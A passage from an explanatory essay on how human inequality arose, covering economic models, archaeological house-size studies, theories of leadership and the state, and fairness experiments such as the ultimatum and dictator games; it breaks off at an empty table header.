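Dow and Reed assume that insiders can deter intruders without effort or losses and that they share equally. They also leave out joint resistance by commoners, which is harder to justify. If the population in the example reached 100, about 27 commoners would work for the 25 insiders at the best site, and they would have a fair chance of taking it by force. The model does not include what might stop them, such as divisions among the commoners or armed followers of the elite. Even a successful revolt might not bring equality to the region, because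 the new owners would have the same reason to keep others out.

The best support for the model comes from places where outsiders seem to have suffered before any chiefs appeared. On Santa Rosa, one of California's Channel Islands, skeletons from about 2,200 to 1,000 years ago show worsening health, and men became shorter. Archaeologists date the first chiefdoms there to about 1,300 years ago. Anaemia was also more common on the islands with poorer resources, even though people had canoes and could have moved. In Polynesia, people settled Fiji and its neighbours about 3,000 years ago, but there is little direct evidence of hierarchy for the next 2,000 years. Hilltop settlements and fortifications from the last 500 of those years suggest that groups were already fighting to keep others off their land.

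Dow and Reed say that none of their cases fully supports the theory. Declining health could have other causes, such as disease in larger villages. Dow and Reed's emphasis on population also seems to conflict with Smith and Codding's result for population pressure. The two are compatible if pressure means too many people for the available food, because in the model average food per person stays the same in the long run however dense the population becomes. But density itself should then predict inequality. The best test would be to follow many sites of known quality in one region over time.

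Wilson and Codding (2021), in *The Marginal Utility of Inequality*, propose a similar pair of conditions for unequal wealth within a group. Land must vary in quality, and something must stop people from leaving. If all land were equally good, outsiders would lose nothing by being kept off any one piece. In the terms of the reproductive skew models, closing the good sites reduces what a subordinate could gain by leaving, so a smaller share is enough to keep him in the group.

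### How inheritance turns luck into rank

Dow and Reed explain inequality between groups of people who share equally among themselves. Borgerhoff Mulder, Bowles and colleagues (2009), in *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*, deal with differences between families. Their model uses the logarithm of wealth, so that going from 2 cows to 4 counts as the same step as going from 20 to 40:

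child's log wealth = *b* × parents' log wealth + (1 − *b*) × average log wealth + shock

The number *b* measures how strongly wealth passes from parents to children. At 0, a rich family's children start level with everyone else's. At 1, they would start with the whole of their parents' advantage. The shock is luck, such as a cattle disease or a good harvest, and its variance is *s*. If log wealth has variance *V* in one generation, in the next it has

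*V*(next) = *b*²*V* + *s*

The variance stops changing when both sides are equal, which gives a long-run value of

*V* = *s* / (1 − *b*²)

With *b* at 0.2, the long-run variance is 1.04*s*, so inequality comes almost entirely from the luck of the present generation. With *b* at 0.6, it rises to 1.56*s*, because families are still affected by some of their ancestors' good and bad luck.

Inheritance matters even more for how long particular families stay ahead. Suppose a family has four times the typical wealth. With *b* at 0.2, its children can expect about 1.3 times the typical wealth and its grandchildren about the typical amount. With *b* at 0.6, the children can expect 2.3 times the typical wealth, the grandchildren 1.6 times and the great-grandchildren 1.3 times.

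Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues estimated *b* from 43 measures of wealth in 21 populations. They counted three kinds of wealth: material (land, livestock, houses), embodied (strength, skill, body weight, number of surviving children) and relational (partners in sharing or exchange). Ethnographers who knew each society judged how much each kind contributed to a household's well-being, and the researchers used these judgements as weights.

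| Economy | Populations | Weight of material wealth | *b* for material wealth | *b* for all wealth | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 5 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Gardening | 4 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Herding | 4 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Farming | 8 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

Gardeners, who grow crops without ploughs on land that is not scarce, are about as equal as foragers, so domesticating plants does not by itself produce lasting inequality. Herders and farmers depend on wealth that parents can hand over directly. The average *b* is 0.66 for livestock and 0.45 for farmland, against 0.17 for hunting success. Among foragers and gardeners, a child from the richest tenth of families was a little over three times as likely as a child from the poorest tenth to end up in the richest tenth. The ratio was about 11 among farmers and more than 20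 among herders.

The greater importance of material wealth accounts for 45% of the difference in *b* between the two pairs of economies. The other 55% comes from rules and customs, mainly because foragers and gardeners pass on less of whatever material wealth they have. Some herders in Madagascar hold lavish funeral feasts that use up the wealth of the richest families. People can therefore own heritable property and still limit how much their children keep.

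The figures are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Some are based on a few dozen parent-child pairs, including 26 for the Ju/'hoansi, and one estimate for herders is 0.96 with a standard error of 0.42. The foraging sample also contains no society with nobles and slaves, because the salmon fishers' old way of life ended before anyone could collect such data.

Inheritance also explains less of the gap in inequality than the table might suggest. If *s* were the same everywhere, the overall values of *b* would imply a long-run variance only about 11% larger among farmers than among foragers. But if log wealth is normally distributed, raising the Gini coefficient from the foragers' 0.25 to the farmers' 0.48 takes about four times the variance. So farmers must have had larger shocks, or their advantages must last longer than *b* implies. Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues could not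 measure *s* directly, so we can't tell from their data how much each contributes.

Both are plausible. *Inheritance and inequality among nomads of South Siberia* reports that herds can multiply exponentially in good years and that owners of large herds can build up wealth faster than owners of small ones, so an early lucky gain keeps growing. Advantages can also skip a generation. According to *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects*, grandparents' wealth predicts a person's wealth in modern societies even after controlling for parents' wealth, and some studies of five generations put the correlation at 0.70 to 0.75. A *b* of 0.75 would give a long-run variance of 2.3*s*.

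### Measuring ancient inequality from house sizes

Archaeologists can use the floor areas of houses to estimate differences in wealth. *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies* (Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues, 2025) compiles the areas of 47,019 dwellings, including storage space, at 1,173 sites spanning more than 10,000 years. Each site had at least five dwellings from about the same time.

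Kohler and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient for each site by treating floor area as wealth. A hamlet with five houses of 40, 50, 50, 60 and 100 square metres would have a coefficient of 0.173. With five houses the coefficient can't exceed 0.8, so they multiply it by *n*/(*n* − 1), here 5/4, which gives 0.22. If the largest house had 175 square metres instead of 100, the corrected coefficient would be 0.37.

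Those two values are the averages for the earliest and latest groups of sites in the sample. Kohler and colleagues dated each site relative to when growing crops became common in its region.

| Time since cultivation became common | Sites | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Before, or no cultivation | 121 | 0.22 |
| 0 to 1,500 years | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 years | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 years | 241 | 0.34 |
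| More than 4,500 years | 103 | 0.37 |

Inequality barely rose for more than a thousand years after farming began. In small settlements outside any larger network of towns and villages, it hardly rose at all, and the average inequality coefficient stayed near 0.25 whether or not people grew crops. Inequality increased where larger settlements ranked above smaller ones, especially in the top-ranking settlements, where the coefficient was typically about 0.10 higher than in small ones. Rich elites usually appeared much later than farming, so theories that they organised the change to farming are probably wrong.

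The averages do not show how the same villages changed over time, and the mix of regions differs between groups. Central Mexico supplies 107 of the 335 sites in the third group, Britain 157 of the 241 in the fourth, and West Asia and Cyprus about half of those in the last. Kohler and colleagues used whatever data their regional specialists could obtain, and only 14 sites are in Africa. In their regressions, which allow for differences between regions, a site's place in the settlement network and the scarcity of land were still among the best predictors of inequality. But the regression for the whole sample explains only about a third of the variation in inequality between sites.

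House size is also a very incomplete measure of wealth. A family may keep its wealth in cattle or jewellery, and a large house may hold a large family. Slaves and the very poor often lived in dwellings that have left little trace. On the northwest coast, a noble, his relatives, commoners and slaves could all live in one plank house, so comparing houses leaves out some of the greatest inequality. Kohler and colleagues' 16 sites from this coast have coefficients of up to 0.38, far above the average for sites without farming, and the true differences were probably larger.

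Calculating the coefficient site by site misses inequality between sites. In the Dow and Reed example with 45 people, everyone at each site eats equally well, so every site would have a coefficient of 0, although the insiders at the best site are better off. If the model is right, some inequality between villages began during the long period when house sizes within villages hardly differed. The delay of more than a thousand years therefore applies to inequality within settlements, and the poor health of people on the Channel Islands before the first chiefs is a reason to look for inequality between settlements earlier.

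The delay has at least two possible causes. Early farmers may have kept the foragers' habit of putting down anyone who gained too much status, or early crops may have produced too little surplus for anyone to accumulate wealth. Kohler and colleagues do not rule out either. They think this levelling weakened later, when families moved to larger settlements and lost the face-to-face ties that had made sharing and ridicule effective.

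Smith, Mattison and DiNapoli point out in *Institutionalized Inequality in Small-Scale Societies* that people with our mental abilities lived for hundreds of thousands of years before there is much sustained evidence of stratification, which begins about 12,000 years ago. Singh and Glowacki's objection applies here, since many of the places most likely to have had earlier ranked societies are now under the sea. But over the period the houses cover, inequality grew while human minds stayed much the same. This is further evidence that equality had depended on conditions that let people refuse, though it does not show that people stopped valuing fairness.

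### When land became scarcer than labour

The gardeners in Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues' sample were about as equal as foragers because their farming depended mainly on labour. When land is plentiful, a family's harvest depends on how many people can dig, weed and spread manure. A man who claimed ten times as much land as his neighbours would gain little, because his family couldn't work it all and his neighbours could clear their own plots instead of working for him. Parents also can't leave their children a large supply of free workers.

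Land-limited farming begins when another field would add more to the harvest than another worker. The owner of extra fields then has something that others need and that his children can inherit. Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality*, classified sites in the same database as labour-limited or land-limited using evidence other than house size, such as animal bones, plant remains, terraces and written records. The average Gini coefficient was 0.239 at 734 labour-limited sites and 0.394 at 442 land-limited ones. Land-limited sites were more unequal on average in every major region, and their households also had more unequal storage space where archaeologists could measure it.

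Average inequality at labour-limited sites stayed around 0.25 for thousands of years after farming began, so the rise in the whole sample came largely from the spread of land-limited farming. The two groups overlap a good deal, however, and some labour-limited societies built large towns, such as Cahokia on the Mississippi, with smaller settlements around them.

In Europe and Asia, oxen often brought about lasting inequality. A household with a team of oxen to pull a plough can farm far more land, with less work on each field, and households without oxen fall behind. In Bronze Age Mesopotamia, elite households lent oxen to sharecroppers. The owners of large fields still needed many workers at harvest, which gave people with too little land a reason to work for them.

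Most of the Americas had no draught animals, so people had to build terraces, canals or drained fields by hand to create more good land. Families could build small terraces themselves, but rulers such as the Inka moved whole communities to work on large ones. These systems were less durable. After farming began, inequality in the Americas rose and then declined, while in Europe, Asia and Africa it kept rising on average.

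The correlation does not show that land scarcity came before inequality, because people who seize the best fields can make land scarce for everyone else. Bogaard and colleagues accept that land-limited farming and inequality may have developed together. They also found large cities where land was scarce but house sizes differed only moderately, including Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley, and they attribute this partly to shared government.

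Technology could also reduce inequality. In Kohler and colleagues' regression for the whole sample, house sizes differed more at sites where people rode animals and less at sites where they smelted iron. Iron ore is common, so iron tools may have helped poor farmers produce more. Iron weapons were also cheaper than bronze ones, so rulers could arm more men, who may have gained bargaining power as a result. During the first 1,500 years after cultivation became common, however, iron smelting was associated with larger differences in house size, perhaps because few people had iron yet.

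## How leaders became rulers and what limited them

Rich families in early farming villages could hire their poorer neighbours but couldn't yet tax them, because the poor outnumbered the rich and had long experience of bringing down bullies. A man with soldiers could have forced people to obey, but he needed a surplus to pay the soldiers, and he could hardly collect one before people obeyed him. One possible explanation is that people at first accepted leaders because leaders were useful.

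### Why followers might accept a leader

Hooper, Kaplan and Boone (2010), in *A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups*, consider a joint project such as a whale hunt. Each member who contributes gives up *c* and produces *b*, which all *n* members share equally. A contributor gets back only *b*/*n*, so contributing benefits him only if *b*/*n* is greater than *c*. If *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, everyone gains 1 per round when all contribute. But in a group of ten, a contributor gets back only 0.2 for the 1 he gives up, so each person does better to shirk.

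Members could watch one another and punish shirkers. If watching one person takes 0.05 units per round, punishing one takes 0.15, and the group stays together for ten rounds on average, someone who enforces the rules alone comes out ahead only in a group of 13 or fewer. People who contribute but leave the enforcing to others do even better, so few members of large groups enforce the rules, and cooperation fails.

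The group could instead let one person do all the watching in return for a share *t* of what the others produce. With *n* followers and watching costs of *c*ₘ per follower, each round gives

follower: (1 − *t*)*b* − *c*

leader: (*tb* − *c*ₘ)*n*

Both do better than in a failed project if *t* is between *c*ₘ/*b* and 1 − *c*/*b*, here between 2.5% and 50%. Where it ends up within that range depends on how easily followers can replace the leader. If several people would do the job and the followers choose the cheapest, competition lowers *t* until the leader earns no more than a follower:

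*t* = (*b* − *c* + *c*ₘ*n*) / [*b*(*n* + 1)]

If replacing the leader is difficult, he can overcharge each follower by almost as much as the follower would lose by replacing him. If the followers have no other possible leader, he can take everything they gain from cooperating.

| Followers' alternatives | 10 followers: share taken | Follower gets | Leader gets | 100 followers: share taken | Follower gets | Leader gets |
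|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of leader | 6.8% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 3.0% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Replacement costs each follower 0.2 per round | 16.8% | 0.66 | 2.9 | 13.0% | 0.74 | 20.9 |
| No other leader | 50% | 0 | 9.5 | 50% | 0 | 95 |

When leaders must compete for followers, each follower gives up less to support a leader in a large group because more people share the burden. But a leader whom followers can't easily replace gains far more in a large group, since he takes more from each follower than a competing leader could, and there are more followers to take it from.

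Some foragers and fishers have leaders only for tasks that need many people. At Lamalera in Indonesia, a manager organises the crews of eight to twelve men who hunt sperm whales, but nobody does this for small-scale fishing there. In northern Alaska, Inuit crews hunted bowhead whales under a chief. The nearby Mackenzie Inuit drove small beluga whales into shallow water from one-man kayaks, kept whatever they speared, and had much weaker hunt leaders. Foragers often have leaders for war too. In a standard sample of the world's societies, 81% of the foraging peoples had a formal or informal war leader.

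These cases link leadership to large joint tasks, but they don't show that followers always gained from it. Despots have often justified their power by claiming to be useful. The archaeologist Timothy Earle found in 1978 that farmers had often built very large irrigation systems bit by bit and maintained them without a strong ruler, although irrigation had once been the favourite example of a project that required one. Hooper and colleagues expect their theory to explain only part of the differences in rank between societies.

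### How a useful leader escapes control

Powers and Lehmann (2014), in *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership*, simulated how followers could lose the ability to choose. Their agents live on 50 patches of land and inherit from their parents a preference for or against having a leader. A group of *n* agents produces a surplus with probability exp(−γ*n*), so large groups often fail to coordinate. In one run, γ was 0.01 with a leader and 0.1 without one, so a group of 20 succeeded 82% of the time with a leader and 14% without.

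The leader keeps part of the surplus and uses it to raise more children. The rest increases the number of people the land can support, and a larger group produces a larger surplus. In that run, groups grew from about 40 people to about 80 as the preference for leaders spread. Followers could benefit even when the leader kept a large share, because leaderless groups rarely produced any surplus.

Population growth then makes it hard to return to living without a leader. People with and without leaders compete for the same space, so a big group crowds out anyone who tries to live independently beside it. At the model's settings, a lone independent person has about 1.2 surviving children next to a group of 20 with a leader, but about 0.6 next to a group of 80. Independence dies out once the group has more than about 32 members. When Powers and Lehmann changed the settings so that the surplus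 added few people, hierarchy appeared but did not last.

How much a leader takes depends on how easily people can leave. Followers' children move away if he keeps more of the surplus than they will tolerate, but some die on the way. When moving is safe, leaders who keep too much lose followers, so leaders share most of the surplus. When one in five movers dies, followers evolve to tolerate more and leaders evolve to take more. In models of reproductive skew, subordinates likewise get a smaller share when they would do worse by leaving.

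Early states in Peru arose in narrow farming valleys, which Powers explains in Live Science's *Origins of Hierarchy* people could leave only by a dangerous journey over the mountains. In the Amazon basin, where farmers could easily find land elsewhere, states were much slower to form. Deserts on both sides of the Nile similarly made it hard to escape the pharaohs.

Powers and Lehmann assume that leaders are good at producing a surplus. In their model, followers can leave but can't overthrow a leader, although one parameter represents resistance by limiting how much a leader can gain. There is little evidence to test the sequence of events. Commenting on the study, Boehm said researchers have good descriptions of societies before and after the change but none of the transition itself, according to Archaeology's *Model Suggests Benefits of Hierarchical Cultures* (2014).

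### Leaders who come and go

Bryden, Silverman and Powers (2022), in *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures*, asked why some groups have no leader, some change leaders often and some keep one. In their model, 50 identical people each maintain three relationships. At every step they put a fifth of their status, which stands for wealth and influence, into all their relationships, including those that others started. The person who started a relationship then shares what is in it with their partner, who receives a fraction *q*. People can also drop their least valuable relationship and try somebody new.

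When *q* is close to 0.5, nobody stays ahead. At 0.532, only a 53 to 47 split, there was a single leader 98% of the time, but the average leader lasted about 7,000 of the 2 million steps. At a slightly higher *q*, one leader was never replaced. Small changes in the terms on which people deal with each other can therefore make a temporary position permanent. Bryden and colleagues suggest that stored food or weapons had this effect, because someone who controls a lot can offer a little and receive more in return.

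The model leaves out force, death and inheritance. Bryden and colleagues chose settings that produce changes on the timescale of early farming societies, and they have not yet tested the model against data.

### How unequal societies could spread

Hierarchy may have become common because unequal societies took over more land, even if egalitarian peoples never accepted rulers. In *The Spread of Inequality*, Rogers, Deshpande and Feldman (2011) simulated 100 sites, each producing enough food for 500 people a year. Members of egalitarian societies shared shortages equally. In unequal societies, five classes took their food in order of rank, and the top class's allocation was up to ten times the bottom class's.

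When harvests were constant, the egalitarian populations were larger, crashed less often and seldom died out. The unequal ones never stabilized, because the upper classes kept growing while food ran out for those below. These crises also drove people to move, and in simulation runs that began with five societies of each type and 90 empty sites, the unequal societies filled the empty land faster. They also did better when harvests varied, because deaths fell mainly on the lower classes, while shortages in an egalitarian society affected everyone.

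This mechanism works only if something maintains the classes. When Rogers and colleagues stopped refilling the lower classes in their simulation with people from higher ones, the lower classes died out one by one until a single class remained, and the population became stable. They also assume that migrants take their class system with them, although poor people who leave together might not rebuild it. Fifteen archaeological case studies gave the model what they call "modest support", and two contradicted it. The simulation also leaves out conquest, which probably helped unequal societies expand once the empty land was gone.

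### Why grain may have produced states

A state needs regular taxes, and some crops are much easier to tax than others. In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022) compare cereals with roots and tubers such as cassava. Farmers harvest grain all at once, store it for the year and can carry it long distances, so a tax collector knows when to come and can take it away. Cassava can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it, rots soon after harvest and is mostly water, which makes it heavy to carry.

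Mayshar, Moav and Pascali argue that taxation created the surplus that supported rulers, whereas the usual theory is that farming produced the surplus first. Suppose 100 farmers produce 1,000 units of grain and each needs 10 to survive, so there is no surplus. Output is 100 × √(number of farmers), so each farmer produces more when there are fewer of them. If a ruler takes 20%, the population shrinks until farmers again keep 10 each, which happens at 64 farmers. They grow 800 units and the ruler gets 160.

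Grain also attracts bandits, so farmers have a reason to want protection. In the researchers' formal model, a selfish ruler who keeps bandits away still leaves farmers better off than they would be without a state, because he takes less than the bandits would.

Mayshar and colleagues tested the theory on 1,248 societies, most of them described in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. They measured hierarchy in five levels, from no authority above the local community to a large state. Rulers may have made their subjects grow grain, which would link grain to states even if grain had no effect. So they compared societies by how many more calories cereals would yield than tubers, as predicted from the local climate. Growing mainly cereals raised hierarchy by about one level, for example from no chief to a petty chiefdom. Land productivity had no effect once they allowed for the crop, and societies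 that lived on roots and tubers were about as hierarchical as those that did not farm.

The exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492 changed what farmers could grow almost everywhere. Across the territories of 159 modern countries, hierarchy grew where the new crops increased the advantage of cereals, but not where they only made land more productive. This is stronger evidence because it follows the same places over time.

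The evidence that cereals led to hierarchy through taxation is weaker. Only 56 societies had data on taxes, and the link between cereals and heavier taxes was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared societies within continents. Mayshar and colleagues acknowledge that grain could also have led to hierarchy through shared granaries, trade or conflict. Their theory has difficulty explaining Hawaii, where kings ruled a population that lived largely on taro and sweet potatoes. The Inka ruled highland farmers who lived largely on potatoes, but Andean people freeze-dried potatoes to make them keep for years. This suggests that how well a crop stores matters more than whether it is a cereal.

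In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar called productive tubers "a curse of plenty" because they held back states and economic development. But farmers might not have considered cassava a curse, since they could keep it from the tax collector by leaving it in the ground.

### Large societies that stayed fairly equal

Large, complex societies could become very unequal, but many did not. Feinman, Quequezana and Green (2025), in *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, used the same database of ancient house sizes as Kohler and colleagues. They compared the Gini coefficient at each site with the number of levels in its political hierarchy, from one, where all settlements had equal rank, to six in Roman England. The number of levels explained only 16% of the variation in inequality, and population was also a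 weak predictor.

Regional experts also scored how autocratic each society was, based on its economy, leadership and architecture. Among sites with at least 50 measured houses, the number of levels explained 27% of the variation, while a measure combining levels and autocracy explained 42%. Athens and Monte Albán in Mexico, like Teotihuacan and Mohenjo-daro, had fairly collective government and relatively low inequality. In societies with at least three levels, only eight leading settlements, including Babylon and Assur, had a coefficient above 0.75.

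The scores and the house sizes are not fully independent, because the same experts supplied both and a palace could affect both the architecture score and the coefficient. Only 80 of the 643 leading settlements with a score counted as autocratic. Wealthy families may also have caused autocracy rather than resulted from it.

Feinman and colleagues explain the pattern by where rulers got their revenue. Collective governments depended on ordinary people's labour, so they had to provide benefits that kept those people from leaving. Larger populations went with more collective rule among societies with such governments, but not among autocratic ones. Autocrats more often drew on metals, herds or trade routes, which a few people can control without much labour from others. Very high inequality was more common in Southwest Asia, Europe and South America, which had both metals and herd animals. Advanced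 AI could likewise reduce rulers' need for ordinary people's labour.

### When rulers need soldiers and taxpayers

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in *Military Organization and Society* (1954) that inequality depends largely on what share of the population a society needs to fight. If a few armoured horsemen can win battles, they can dominate everyone else, but rulers who need masses of infantry have to offer ordinary men something in return for fighting.

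Rulers who need taxes may also have to seek consent, especially when people can hide or move their wealth. In 1297, Edward I of England needed money for wars in Flanders and Scotland and had to promise not to take such taxes again without the common consent of the realm. A king who could send collectors to the granaries had less need for consent.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that the rich extended the vote because they feared revolution. Suppose the rich have a share θ of all income, and a revolution would destroy a share μ of it. The poor have 1 − θ now and would have 1 − μ after a successful revolution, so they gain from revolting if θ is greater than μ. A lost war or an economic crisis can make revolution temporarily easier. The rich could promise to share more, but the poor know that the rich might break the promise once the danger passes. Giving people the vote is harder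 to undo, so it makes the promise more believable.

Britain in 1918 fits Andreski's argument well. Before the First World War, about two in five men could not vote. After millions had served, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men aged 19 or 20 who had served. Women had to be over 30 and meet a property qualification, which excluded many of the young women who had worked in munitions factories. Military service seems to have mattered more than other war work. But Parliament may also have feared unrest after the Russian Revolution, so we can't tell from this case how much the reform was due to the need for soldiers and how much to the fear of revolt.

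The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that only violent shocks have greatly reduced inequality: mass-mobilisation war, revolution, state collapse and plague. In Japan, the share of income going to the richest 1% fell from about 20% in 1938 to about 6% in 1945. This fall came mostly from wartime controls, inflation and destruction, not from bargaining by workers and soldiers. Mass war can therefore reduce wealth inequality without giving people more power over their rulers.

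In two places, Feinman and colleagues could check Scheidel's claim that inequality falls when states collapse. Inequality in house sizes fell in England after Roman rule ended around AD 410, but it rose in central Mexico after Teotihuacan declined around AD 600.

The Chinese state of Qin shows that rulers who need soldiers don't always have to concede rights. From the fourth century BC it conscripted peasants in huge numbers and rewarded them with land and rank for killing enemies, while taking privileges away from nobles who had not fought. Ordinary men gained wealth and status, but no say in government. The state also grouped households together and punished them for failing to report one another's crimes, which made it dangerous to plan resistance. In 209 BC a group of conscripts started a revolt that helped destroy the dynasty. The Han dynasty that followed lowered the land tax but kept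 rule by emperors.

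## What bargaining experiments show about fairness

Rulers who needed soldiers or taxpayers often treated them better, but historians can rarely tell whether they acted from fear or conviction. Experimenters can separate these motives by asking people to divide money with someone else and varying that person's power to object.

### Offers with and without the power to refuse

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a stranger, the responder. If the responder accepts, both get what the proposer suggested; otherwise, neither gets anything. They play once and anonymously. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

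In the dictator game, the dictator divides the money and the recipient cannot refuse. The difference between what proposers offer in the ultimatum game and what dictators give is therefore a rough estimate of how much of an offer is meant to avoid refusal.

*Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994) reports on students who played the dictator and ultimatum games. When dictators had $10 to divide, 79% gave the recipient something. The most common gift was $3, and 20% gave half. Proposers in the ultimatum game most often offered half. Forsythe and colleagues concluded that fairness alone could not explain the offers. Raising the sum from $5 to $10 made no difference. The ultimatum results were not replicable when no real money was at stake.

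Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of 616 dictator game treatments found that dictators gave about 28% on average. About 36% gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything. A 2004 meta-analysis of ultimatum games by Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues put the average offer at 40%. The 12-point gap suggests that about 30% of the average ultimatum offer is strategic, although the two samples differ in many ways besides the rules.

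The impunity game shows how much the responder's power to punish the proposer matters. In this game, a responder who refuses an offer loses his own share, but the proposer keeps his. Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick had proposers divide $4, either equally or by an unequal split that ranged from $2.20 for the proposer and $1.80 for the responder to $3.80 and $0.20. In the last five rounds of an ordinary ultimatum game with these choices, 30% of games ended with the proposer choosing the unequal split and the responder accepting it. The figure was 46% when the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what, and 100% in the impunity game.

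Proposers in the impunity game may have considered their giving over the whole session, so this result doesn't prove that they are fair only when they have to be. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, found that dictators decide how much to give out of all the money available in a session, not game by game. The impunity players each played ten games, and the unequal splits left the responder an average of $1, or 25%. That is close to what the average dictator gives, so a proposer who took the larger share every time may have felt that he had given enough.

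### A formula for disliking inequality

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people care about their own money and also dislike unequal results, more so when they are behind. If a person gets *x* and the other player gets *y*, the person's satisfaction is

*U* = *x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

where α measures how much he dislikes having less than the other player and β how much he dislikes having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is no larger than α and is below 1.

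Suppose a responder with an α of 0.5 receives an offer of $2 out of $10. He would get $2 and the proposer $8, a gap of $6, so accepting is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. Refusing leaves both with nothing, which is worth 0, so he refuses. An offer of $3 is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, and he accepts. In general he accepts an offer *s* of up to half if *s* − α(10 − 2*s*) is at least 0, which means

*s* ≥ 10α / (1 + 2α)

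| Responder's α | Smallest offer he accepts out of $10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | any amount |
| 0.5 | $2.50 |
| 1 | $3.33 |
| 2 | $4.00 |

A completely selfish proposer facing a responder with an α of 2 would therefore offer $4, which an observer might mistake for generosity.

For a dictator only β matters, because he never has to end up behind. Each dollar he gives away makes him a dollar poorer and narrows the gap by two dollars. If β is above 0.5 he gives until the shares are equal, and if it is below 0.5 he gives nothing. The formula therefore doesn't account for the students who gave $3. It could if a large gap bothered people disproportionately more than a small one, but then it would need another parameter.

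Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, told responders the average offer in other games before they decided whether to accept. This changed neither player's payoff, so the formula predicted no effect, but responders refused more often and proposers offered more. People seem to object to getting less than is customary, as well as to getting less than the other player.

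### Taking away the pressure to give

A dictator may still worry about what the experimenter thinks of him. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues tried to remove this worry in 1994. Each dictator took an envelope to a private place, kept what he wanted and dropped the envelope into a common box. Most envelopes held ten one-dollar bills and ten slips of paper, but two held only paper, so returning no money did not prove that a dictator had been selfish. Two thirds of the dictators gave nothing, and fewer than 6% gave half.

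Bolton and colleagues later tested the effect of an observing experimenter directly and found none. They attribute the differences between studies mainly to the wording of the instructions. Forsythe's students read that the money was "provisionally allocated" to each pair, which may have suggested that it belonged to both. Bolton and colleagues also had dictators divide a gift among several recipients, and most made little effort to treat the recipients equally. This would be odd if they disliked inequality, and it suggests that many dictators follow a rule about how much it is decent to give.

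Changing dictators' options affected their giving more than hiding their identities did. In 2007 John List gave dictators the usual choice of whether to give away some of their money, and about 70% did. When he also let them take one dollar from the other player, about 35% gave. When they could take up to five dollars, about 10% gave and many took all five. Nicholas Bardsley reported a similar drop in giving in 2008. When dictators can take money, keeping only their own looks restrained rather than mean.

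Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007) let dictators avoid learning how their choices affected the other player. In the ordinary version, a dictator could take $6 and leave the other player $1, or take $5 and leave $5. About three quarters chose the equal split. In another version, the dictator saw only his own payoffs of $6 and $5. The $6 option was equally likely to be good or bad for the other player, and the dictator could press a button to find out for free. Nearly half didn't press it, and when the $6 option was bad for the other player, most dictators still chose it. Someone who cared about the result itself would have looked, so the dictators who chose not to look seem to have cared more about not knowingly doing harm.

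People can also play without realising that they are in an experiment. At bus stops in Las Vegas, Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer (2013) had an actor hand strangers some casino chips, saying he was late for a flight and had no time to cash them. None of the strangers gave any chips to a second actor standing nearby, although people who knew they were in a study did give. In the Netherlands, Jan Stoop (2014) found the opposite. He had envelopes containing visible money delivered to the wrong households, and the recipients passed the money on about as generously as people gave in his laboratory. But the envelopes had somebody else's name on them, so keeping one was closer to theft than to declining to give. The two results are compatible if people respect what plainly belongs to someone else but feel much less obliged to share a windfall.

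### Offers in different societies

Nearly all these players lived in rich countries with markets. In the late 1990s, a team led by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Machiguenga responders accepted almost every offer, however small. Some Au and Gnau responders in Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts a person in the giver's debt.

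In a second round of experiments, Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, 2010) ran three games with 2,148 people from 15 populations, ten of them new. They set the stake at a day's local wage and measured contact with markets by the share of calories each household bought. The share was 0% among the Hadza, and 100% in a Missouri town and in Accra, the capital of Ghana. Average gifts in the dictator game ranged from 26% of the stake among the Hadza to 47% in Missouri.

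After the researchers controlled for age, income, education and other factors, offers were 2 to 3.4 percentage points higher for each 20-point increase in the share of calories people bought. That amounts to a difference of 10 to 17 points between people who bought none of their calories and people who bought all of them. Following Islam or Christianity was associated with offers another 6 to 10 points higher. Together, these factors could account for most or all of the difference in offers between the Hadza and Missouri.

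Henrich and colleagues conclude that fairness towards strangers is partly a set of norms that developed alongside markets and large religions. The games seem well suited to detecting such norms, since the players handle cash and know nothing about each other, but they don't show whether people in market societies are fairer in general. The study also compared communities at only one point in time, so it can't show whether markets made people fairer or fair-minded people took more readily to markets.

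The Hadza are the most puzzling case because they share meat from large animals with the whole camp, yet they gave little in every experimental game. Frank Marlowe, who ran the games, sat with one player at a time in a Land Rover with covered windows. He reports the results in *Better to Receive Than to Give*.

| Year | Average dictator gift | Most common gift | Average ultimatum offer | Most common offer | Ultimatum offers refused |
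|---|---|---|---|---|---|
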